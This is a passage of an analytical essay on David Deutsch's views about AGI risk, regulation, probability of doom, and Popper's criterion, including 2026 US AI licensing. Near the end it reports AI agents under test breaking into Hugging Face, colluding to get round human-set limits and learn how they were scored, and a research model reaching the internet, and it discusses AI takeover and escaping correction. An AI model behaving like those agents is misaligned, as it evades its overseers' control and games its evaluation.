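Patel had pressed him harder on gain-of-function research in 2022. Deutsch first answered that, given his belief in open-ended progress, we couldn't say "let's stop it", though it might be reasonable to study how to make laboratories more secure first. He compared this to improving the plastic hoses in an experiment before sending dangerous chemicals through them. He regards deciding what to learn first as a normal scheduling problem in research. Patel then asked whether a government could forbid the work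 until laboratories met a standard. Deutsch said that this would be reasonable in principle, but that he didn't know enough about the laboratories to have a view. He was "very suspicious" of making all of them stop and meet one criterion, because the right criterion depends on the research. For example, he thought the most likely leak was an infected worker walking out of the front door, which better test tubes wouldn't prevent.

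Scheduling safety research first differs little in practice from imposing a temporary halt. In 1974 a group of biologists did both when they asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Most of the work resumed after a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. This is close to what Deutsch conceded to Patel, and it avoids the single criterion he distrusts.

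Some recent proposals for AI are similar. In July 2026 Semafor reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted a US standards body to receive new models 30 days before launch, and wanted the leading companies to slow down together if major risks emerged. The reasoning Deutsch accepted for laboratories would allow him to support such a slowdown if somebody showed him a particular danger and a plan for studying it. He is strongly inclined to oppose stopping research, but doesn't rule it out. For AGI, however, his starship comparison implies that nobody could yet do the safety research that is supposed to come first.

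### Probabilities of doom

People who favour drastic measures often start by asking others for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing human extinction. Deutsch thinks anyone who answers has already lost the argument. An answer of zero means no evidence could change your mind, which breaks the rules of the Bayesian reasoning behind the question. If you say one in a million, the questioner replies that this is far too high a risk of human extinction, so you must do whatever he recommends, whatever the downsides.

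The reply relies on multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. With a chance of one in a million and a loss of eight billion lives, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, which is serious but comparable with many other dangers. If the loss is infinite, the expected loss is infinite for every probability above zero. Any measure that lowers the probability even slightly then seems worth any finite sacrifice.

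Deutsch is right to reject this argument, which also fails by its own standards. A ban on AI has some chance of ending civilisation too, perhaps by delaying a discovery that would have stopped a plague. The expected loss from a ban is then also infinite, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either choice. But the problem comes from treating the loss as infinite. Someone who puts a finite value on human survival can give a probability of extinction without agreeing that any sacrifice is justified to prevent it.

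Deutsch also objects to the probability itself. He says it describes what is in somebody's head, while the real event depends on vast numbers of unknown forces. He would rather discuss what would happen if somebody built a computer that did a particular thing. He accepts probabilities for physical processes that really are random, and for cases like that of a doctor whose patients include many immigrants from a country with the Zika virus.

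Pinker partly defended numerical forecasts. He told Deutsch that people who bet on many events can tell from the money they make or lose whether their confidence matches the world. He had been following a market on whether the president of Harvard would have to resign by the end of the year, and its price rose and fell with the news. He also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research found that people who put numbers on their forecasts and adjust them regularly do better than newspaper pundits. Somebody forecasting a terrorist attack, for example, might start from the number of attacks in the last five years. Deutsch answered that prediction markets reward people for knowing something others don't, as he did when he bought Apple shares while everyone expected the company to go bankrupt. He doubted that betting makes people think more clearly, because it doesn't seem to do that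 for roulette players.

Tetlock's results are good evidence that numerical forecasts can be informative even when nobody has a deep explanation, but much weaker evidence that this holds for forecasts of extinction. Claudine Gay, the president of Harvard, resigned on 2 January 2024, so anyone who had bet that she would resign by the end of 2023 lost by two days and could learn from it. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, and there are no past human extinctions on which to base an estimate. Pinker himself said that a number may be unreasonable where our ignorance is "spectacular". Forecasters can still estimate smaller events that regulators care about, such as whether a model will be able to break into a well-defended network by next summer, and check their record afterwards.

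### Does Popper's criterion count against regulation?

Popper's criterion doesn't rule out regulation. If a law works badly, voters can dismiss the government that passed it, and the next government can repeal it. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper recommended this kind of reform, which he called piecemeal social engineering. Governments make limited changes, compare the results with what they expected, and correct them. He also thought that unrestrained economic freedom would let the strong exploit the weak, and that the state should prevent this.

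Shortly before his death in 1994, Popper proposed that everyone involved in making television should need a licence, which a body like those that discipline doctors could withdraw for life. He was worried about the effect of televised violence on children. Admiring Popper therefore doesn't commit anyone to opposing licences, but his proposal fits badly with his own criterion, because whoever controlled the licences could silence the government's critics.

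A better objection to bans follows from Deutsch's emphasis on detecting mistakes. People can see the harm done by a product their government permits, but if it forbids a product that would have saved lives, nobody can identify the people who died for lack of it, so voters have little reason to demand repeal. Mistakes are easier to notice when only one country has a ban, because its citizens can look at countries without it. A worldwide moratorium would best deal with Deutsch's complaint about bad actors, but it would remove that comparison and make mistakes in it the hardest to discover. An expiry date would help, since supporters would have to make their case again.

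Popper also wanted governments to intervene through a legal framework wherever possible, and to avoid giving officials the power to act as they see fit. People can understand a framework, discuss it, and change it based on experience. Discretionary decisions leave people unable to plan, and are harder to learn from because the public often doesn't know the reasons for them.

### American licensing in 2026

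Applying these ideas to American AI policy is an inference from Popper and Deutsch, and Deutsch might not agree with it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a "voluntary" oversight system for the most capable models. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that national security agencies were to build a classified test of the models' cyber capabilities, and that developers could then ask whether an unreleased model qualified for the scheme. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the White House had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony after technology leaders complained. The loudest complaint was that the order would slow American companies in the race with China. Others feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing.

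That fear proved reasonable, because within weeks the government had shaped the release of two of the most powerful models. The Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", but noted that Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It also mentioned the suspicion that officials were punishing the company for a dispute over military uses of its models.

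The Center for American Progress wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System...* that the administration had reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered or even who had access to it.

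By Popper's criterion, this system makes bad policies easy to remove but hard to detect. A new president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and it is clear which president is responsible for this one, whereas Deutsch usually complains that American government leaves nobody to blame. But voters can't judge a rule they haven't read, and a company that has to withdraw a model can't easily show whether officials acted from fear of the model or dislike of the company. The courts may not help much, since according to an analysis in Just Security, the administration's approach bypasses ordinary rulemaking and, as far as possible, judicial accountability. There are good reasons to keep the questions in a cyber test secret, and Deutsch accepts secrecy for weapons work, but those reasons don't justify hiding which models the rules cover.

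Congress is considering three alternatives, none of which is law yet. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Such laws are harder to repeal than an executive order, but their text is public and people can challenge decisions made under them. They are much closer to the legal framework Popper wanted.

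The bills differ in how much they would let the country learn. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, so it would be hard to see when the regulator had wrongly refused one. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would probably let more models reach the public, and people would discover more of their faults by using them, which helps only if the faults are small enough to fix. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which comes closest to the moratorium Deutsch distrusts.

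None of the bills would override stronger state laws. Americans could therefore compare strict states with lenient ones, unless companies that sell one model nationwide choose to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

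## Could an open society correct its mistakes about AGI in time?

People can correct a mistake only if some of them survive it and still have the power to undo it. Deutsch doesn't claim that this will always be so. In 2016 Harris asked him whether some deep principle of computation or knowledge stops us from building a machine that destroys us. Deutsch said no, and added that our culture has ways of preventing it, but "they're not perfect, and it could happen". He found it plausible both that people will learn to keep civilisation stable indefinitely and that they won't. He called the fear of failure "very rational", because without it nobody would put enough work into preventing failure.

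This sounds more anxious than his 2023 remark that AI doom is a passing fashion. The two are compatible, because he worries about civilisation in general and thinks AGI adds little to that worry. He compared the West to a well-designed submarine whose passengers believe they are in a motorboat and are about to open the hatches for a better view. They would have little chance to learn from that mistake. Brockman's introduction to Deutsch's essay noted that several other contributors to the book would consider it dangerous to let an AGI think whatever it likes. Critics have given several reasons why, if that were a mistake, society might also have little chance to learn from it.

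### Minds that think a million times faster

Deutsch had compared rebellious AGIs to wayward teenagers, so Harris asked him to imagine teenagers who think a million times faster than their parents. In a week they would do about 20,000 years of thinking, and their goals could move far from ours before anyone noticed.

Deutsch answered that AGIs would do one year of thinking before they did 20,000. After one year, he said, they would still be close to us and would want to take us along. If they were five years ahead, we could adopt their ideas where those were better than ours and persuade them where they were worse. At a million times human speed, this would leave very little time for persuasion, because a year of thinking would take about 32 seconds and five years less than three minutes. But Deutsch didn't expect machines to jump to that speed. He said people will be able to build minds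 that take years to leave us behind before anyone can build ones that do it in minutes, and people will be able to add the same technology to their own brains.

His reply therefore depends on brain enhancement keeping up with AGI. Harris asked what would happen if enhancement proved harder than building AGI, so that we needed a superintelligent AI to tell us how to connect ourselves to it. Deutsch found this "a bit implausible" but accepted it for the sake of argument. He said the gap in values would then be like the gap between us and our descendants 20,000 years from now, whose ways we might wrongly think horrible. Harris objected that the change would happen to people alive today, who might be in the way. He was right, because our distant descendants can't kill us. Cultural change over 20,000 years also passes through hundreds of generations, each of which can argue with the next.

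Human enhancement currently looks slower to develop than AGI. Implants let some paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer, but no implant makes anyone think faster. In 2025 Deutsch said on *Strange Loop*, a podcast by the software company Sana, that an AGI that thinks quickly is only an AGI with a fast computer, and that "a human can have a fast computer" too. He also guessed that language models let him write about twice as fast as before. That is a useful gain, but owning a fast computer is different from being one, because the owner still has to read the output. If AGI arrives first, a government could limit how fast AGIs run until humans catch up. On Deutsch's view AGIs are people, so the government would be restricting the thinking of people who had done nothing wrong.

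Deutsch's better answer is that a machine can't improve itself by thinking alone. In the conversation that Walker published, Deutsch called runaway self-improvement one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario. To get better hardware, a machine has to do science, and experiments take time however fast it thinks. An astronomer who needs three years of data from a satellite has to wait three years for it. But Deutsch accepted that a pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will get ten times as much done. Some of the most worrying things an AGI could do are closer to mathematics than to astronomy. To find a flaw in a program, for example, it needs only a computer to test its ideas on. The need for experiments would therefore slow down an AGI inventing a weapon much more than one breaking into other people's computers.

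Deutsch's replies also assume that speed and memory are the only advantages an AGI could have over us, which he infers from universality. Patel attacked this in *Contra David Deutsch on AI* in January 2022. According to the summary on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, the theory "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". Patel raised both points with Deutsch in their interview. A cat may climb onto a counter and jump at a door handle without having seen it done, which looks a lot like a guess followed by a test. The IQ scores of identical twins brought up in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely, Patel said, as one person's scores on different days.

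Deutsch answered that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program that lets it cope with unfamiliar surroundings without creativity. He suggested that the twins might share some unidentified trait that affects how adults treat them, for example between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. But an unidentified trait could account for almost any correlation, and Deutsch usually rejects explanations that flexible. Even if he is wrong about this, he could still be right that people can eventually understand anything. But a society may not have that long to correct a dangerous mistake. If an AGI needs an hour to reach an idea that takes most people ten years, it hardly matters that they would reach it eventually.

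### Black balls and cheap bombs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and nobody can put a ball back. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what would have happened if physicists had found an easy way to make nuclear bombs from ordinary materials.

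Deutsch told Patel that he doesn't think the urn works like that, because every white ball people take out reduces the number of black ones left. For example, once doctors can make a vaccine quickly, a virus that would have ended civilisation may cause only a bad winter. He admitted that this isn't a law of nature and that the next ball could be black.

This reply works only if the danger falls fast enough. Suppose each draw has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a black ball. Civilisation then has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 draws and no chance of surviving for ever. If each discovery instead makes the next draw 1 percent less dangerous, the risks of all future draws add up to about 10 percent, so civilisation has roughly a 90 percent chance of lasting for ever. But suppose the danger falls more slowly, from one in 1,000 to one in 1,001, then to one in 1,002, and so on.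 Although the danger never stops falling, the chance of surviving 9,000 draws is only about 10 percent, and the chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero with further draws.

Deutsch would reject these probabilities, since nobody can know what people will discover. He would still need some reason to think that protective knowledge will grow faster than dangerous knowledge. The same discovery often provides both. Cheap DNA synthesis helps vaccine makers, and it would also help someone who wanted to make a virus.

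Deutsch's evidence is that we have been getting safer throughout the history of civilisation. Plagues once killed a third or a half of the population, and they could have killed 99 percent. A ten-kilometre asteroid would have wiped out our ancestors at any time in the past two million years, whereas now, he said, it would just mean "higher taxation". That is too optimistic, because the asteroid that NASA pushed off course in a 2022 test was about 160 metres across, and a ten-kilometre one has about a quarter of a million times the volume. It is more reassuring that astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none is due to hit us in the next century. Deutsch is broadly right about natural dangers, but weapons, unlike asteroids, become more dangerous as people learn more physics.

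Cowen, who gives humanity only about another 700 years, had made a different objection on Patel's podcast. Patel had told him Deutsch's view that creative societies will invent protections faster than static ones can invent weapons. As Patel recounted it to Deutsch, Cowen replied that this may be so, but that destroying things costs much less than building them, and he asked what happens when a bomb costs $60,000. By Deutsch's own figures, if one person in 100 million is a serious danger to society, about 80 such people are alive today. Many of them could probably find $60,000, though hardly any could get a nuclear weapon now.

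Deutsch answered mainly in terms of present weapons. He doubted that we could end civilisation "even if we wanted to". He thought even an all-out attempt would cause terrible suffering but leave survivors determined not to repeat it. Six years earlier, in 2016, he had told Harris that knowledge might "need only be misused once to end the whole project of humanity". The two remarks are consistent if the earlier one was about knowledge people will have one day and the later one was about weapons they already have. But then the later remark is no reassurance about AGI, which nobody has built yet. In 2025 he sounded more as he had in 2016, telling *Strange Loop* that there is "no upper limit to the size of error we can make", and that every creative society before the Enlightenment had destroyed itself by impeding its own ability to solve problems.

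Popper wanted people to be able to correct their rulers' mistakes without bloodshed, so a war that killed billions would be a failure by his standard, however much the survivors learned from it.

Bostrom thinks that if some possible technology would by default destroy the civilization that invents it, the world may need extremely effective policing and much stronger global governance. A follower of Popper would ask how anyone could remove the people in charge of these institutions.

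### Rulers nobody can remove

Elections remove governments only because officials, police officers and soldiers act on the result. A coup by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not attack the Russian parliament. A ruler with an army of obedient machines would not face such a refusal.

Deutsch hasn't applied Popper's criterion to this case, but its implications are fairly clear. The criterion counts against letting any AGI, company or government gain power that nobody else can take away, even if it governs well, just as Popper objected to benevolent dictators. An AGI could still hold office if voters could dismiss it.

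The computer scientist David Duvenaud described an economic version of the danger on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Once machines do the work, governments lose that reason to treat people well. Duvenaud expects many citizens to become more or less full-time activists, because lobbying the state for a larger income will be their only way to get ahead.

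Deutsch's confidence in open societies depends on a similar link. He thinks static societies fall behind because creativity needs freedom. If a dictator could get new weapons and medicines from obedient machines, he would lose much less by suppressing his citizens' creativity.

Deutsch's proposal helps here, though he hasn't defended it on these grounds. An AGI that is free to refuse requests could refuse a tyrant's orders, as the Soviet troops did. On this danger, his free AGIs look safer than the obedient tools that Pinker prefers, though they might also choose to support the tyrant, as many people have.

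Free AGIs could also copy themselves, which creates another difficulty. In *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), the investor Naval Ravikant asked Deutsch what would happen if somebody replicated a mind a billion times. Deutsch said people exaggerate both the problem and the opportunity, because computing isn't free. Two copies on one computer each get half the memory and half the processing time. To run a copy on a second computer, somebody has to buy that computer, and the AGI has to own the computer it runs on, since otherwise it is a slave.

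On *Strange Loop*, he added that an AGI would rarely want a clone, because people are economically valuable for their differences and a clone would want the same perfect job as the original. An AGI that wanted to think more would sooner buy extra capacity for its existing computer. Gustav Söderström of Spotify suggested that two Deutsches working in parallel would have achieved more than one. Deutsch replied that two lifetimes in a row would be good, but that two at once would be spent doing the same thing. This is odd given his belief that any person can learn anything, since a clone could surely learn a different trade.

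Copies of an AGI could be very useful to a politician even if they were useless to employers. Labour won the British election of 2024 with about 9.7 million votes. If a computer that could run an AGI cost £1,000, an AGI could outvote all of Labour's voters by spending £10 billion on copies of itself. The largest technology companies each spend more than that on data centres in a year.

Deutsch accepts that the institution of one person, one vote is "going to have to be modified", but he doesn't think this is a big deal. He points out that immigrants, children and foreign visitors can't vote either, and we manage to give them human rights. He thinks we can adjust the institutions of property and politics to suit AGIs "with a bit of goodwill".

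Existing voting rules for children and immigrants may not be enough to deal with AGIs that can copy themselves, because children grow up and many immigrants become citizens. If copies never got a vote, they would be people living under rulers they could not remove, which Popper's criterion condemns. If they shared one vote with the original, two copies who had disagreed about everything for ten years would each have half a say. A waiting period, like the one for immigrants, would stop an AGI from copying itself to win next month's election, but a patient AGI could start earlier. People would have to agree on a rule before somebody had ten million copies with an interest in the outcome.

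### Capable systems that are not people

Deutsch's plan for AGI is largely to give it rights and a good upbringing. Neither protects against a machine that isn't a person, and such a machine can still do a lot of damage.

In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), the law professor Peter Salib argued that giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue people would reduce the risk of their attacking humanity. An AI that can trade with people has something to lose by fighting them. His argument supports Deutsch's fear of a slave revolt without relying on Deutsch's theory of persons, since it should work for anything that has lasting goals and can plan. But it won't work for a system that does harm while finishing a task and has nothing to buy.

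For AI that isn't AGI, Deutsch relies on ordinary product safety. Walker suggested to him and Pinker that we should worry about the most incompetent developers, especially in a race they could win by cutting corners. Pinker answered that building a sophisticated system takes a large network of people, so the builders face the usual constraints on any company. He expected the real safety problems to become apparent "as we develop particular systems" and see the harm they do. He also said we don't know whether defenders would outsmart somebody who used AI to design a supervirus. Deutsch totally agreed, as long as they were still talking about AI and not AGI.

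A problem of this sort arose in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test. The incident was hardly a slave revolt, but it wasn't much like a fault in a car either, because the agents had worked together to get round limits that people had set.

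OpenAI described its later changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains such models without a live connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Its staff must also set out the evidence that a model is safe, and review that evidence before more people can use the model.

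An admirer of Deutsch could reasonably count this as a success. People noticed the mistake, outsiders investigated it and published what they found, and the company changed its rules within months. California also sued OpenAI over the break-in. Nobody had to predict the failure, and a safety law written a year earlier might well have targeted something else.

But the correction began only after the break-in at Hugging Face. The research model reached the internet two months later, so whatever OpenAI had learned from July wasn't enough to prevent another containment failure. OpenAI also decided for itself when to pause and restart. Voters can't dismiss a company's managers as they can a government that mishandles a crisis, and a lawsuit or a new law may take years. The episode is good evidence that an open society can recover from an error of this size, but much weaker evidence about larger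 errors or faster machines. For a mind as fast as the ones Harris imagined, 35 seconds would be more than a year of thinking time. Present systems are far slower than that, but a company that relies on halting them will have to do so more quickly as they become faster.

It is also uncertain how long such systems will remain AI in Deutsch's sense. In *The Deutsch Files I*, Brett Hall, who interviews Deutsch with Ravikant and defends his views, asked who would prompt a future ChatGPT if somebody put it into a robot and sent it out to gather data, and how it would know which data were relevant. People work out for themselves what to ignore, and Hall thinks that creativity and disobedience go together, because anyone who improves a theory has to reject part of the old one. The agents of July 2026 showed how far a system can go beyond what anybody intended once it has a prompt, but they don't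 refute Hall, because they had been given a task.

In the same conversation, Deutsch said of chatbots that "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong", and that he didn't think they would. As MoveTheNeedle.news reported, Alpöge and Claude proved the conjecture, also known as the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The proof doesn't necessarily make Claude a person, since Deutsch was talking about whether such programs understand mathematics and Alpöge guided the search, but Deutsch did choose the test himself.

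Other critics think training could produce the qualities he says are missing. One reader made this case in a reply published by The Deep Dish, a blog whose author had argued that an AGI would be a very different kind of algorithm from a language model. The reader wrote that sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, will select for creativity and agency because they are useful, as they were to our ancestors.

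Deutsch's account of prehistory strengthens this reader's case. If creativity first spread because it helped people learn customs, then natural selection produced creative people while favouring something else, and without anyone understanding how. Yet Deutsch told *Strange Loop* that the sign of AGI would be a published theory of what general intelligence is. His plan for bringing up AGIs well also depends on their makers knowing that they are doing something new. If training can produce a person by accident, a company could own one for years without realising it, and the person's upbringing would consist of whatever rewards had made it useful.
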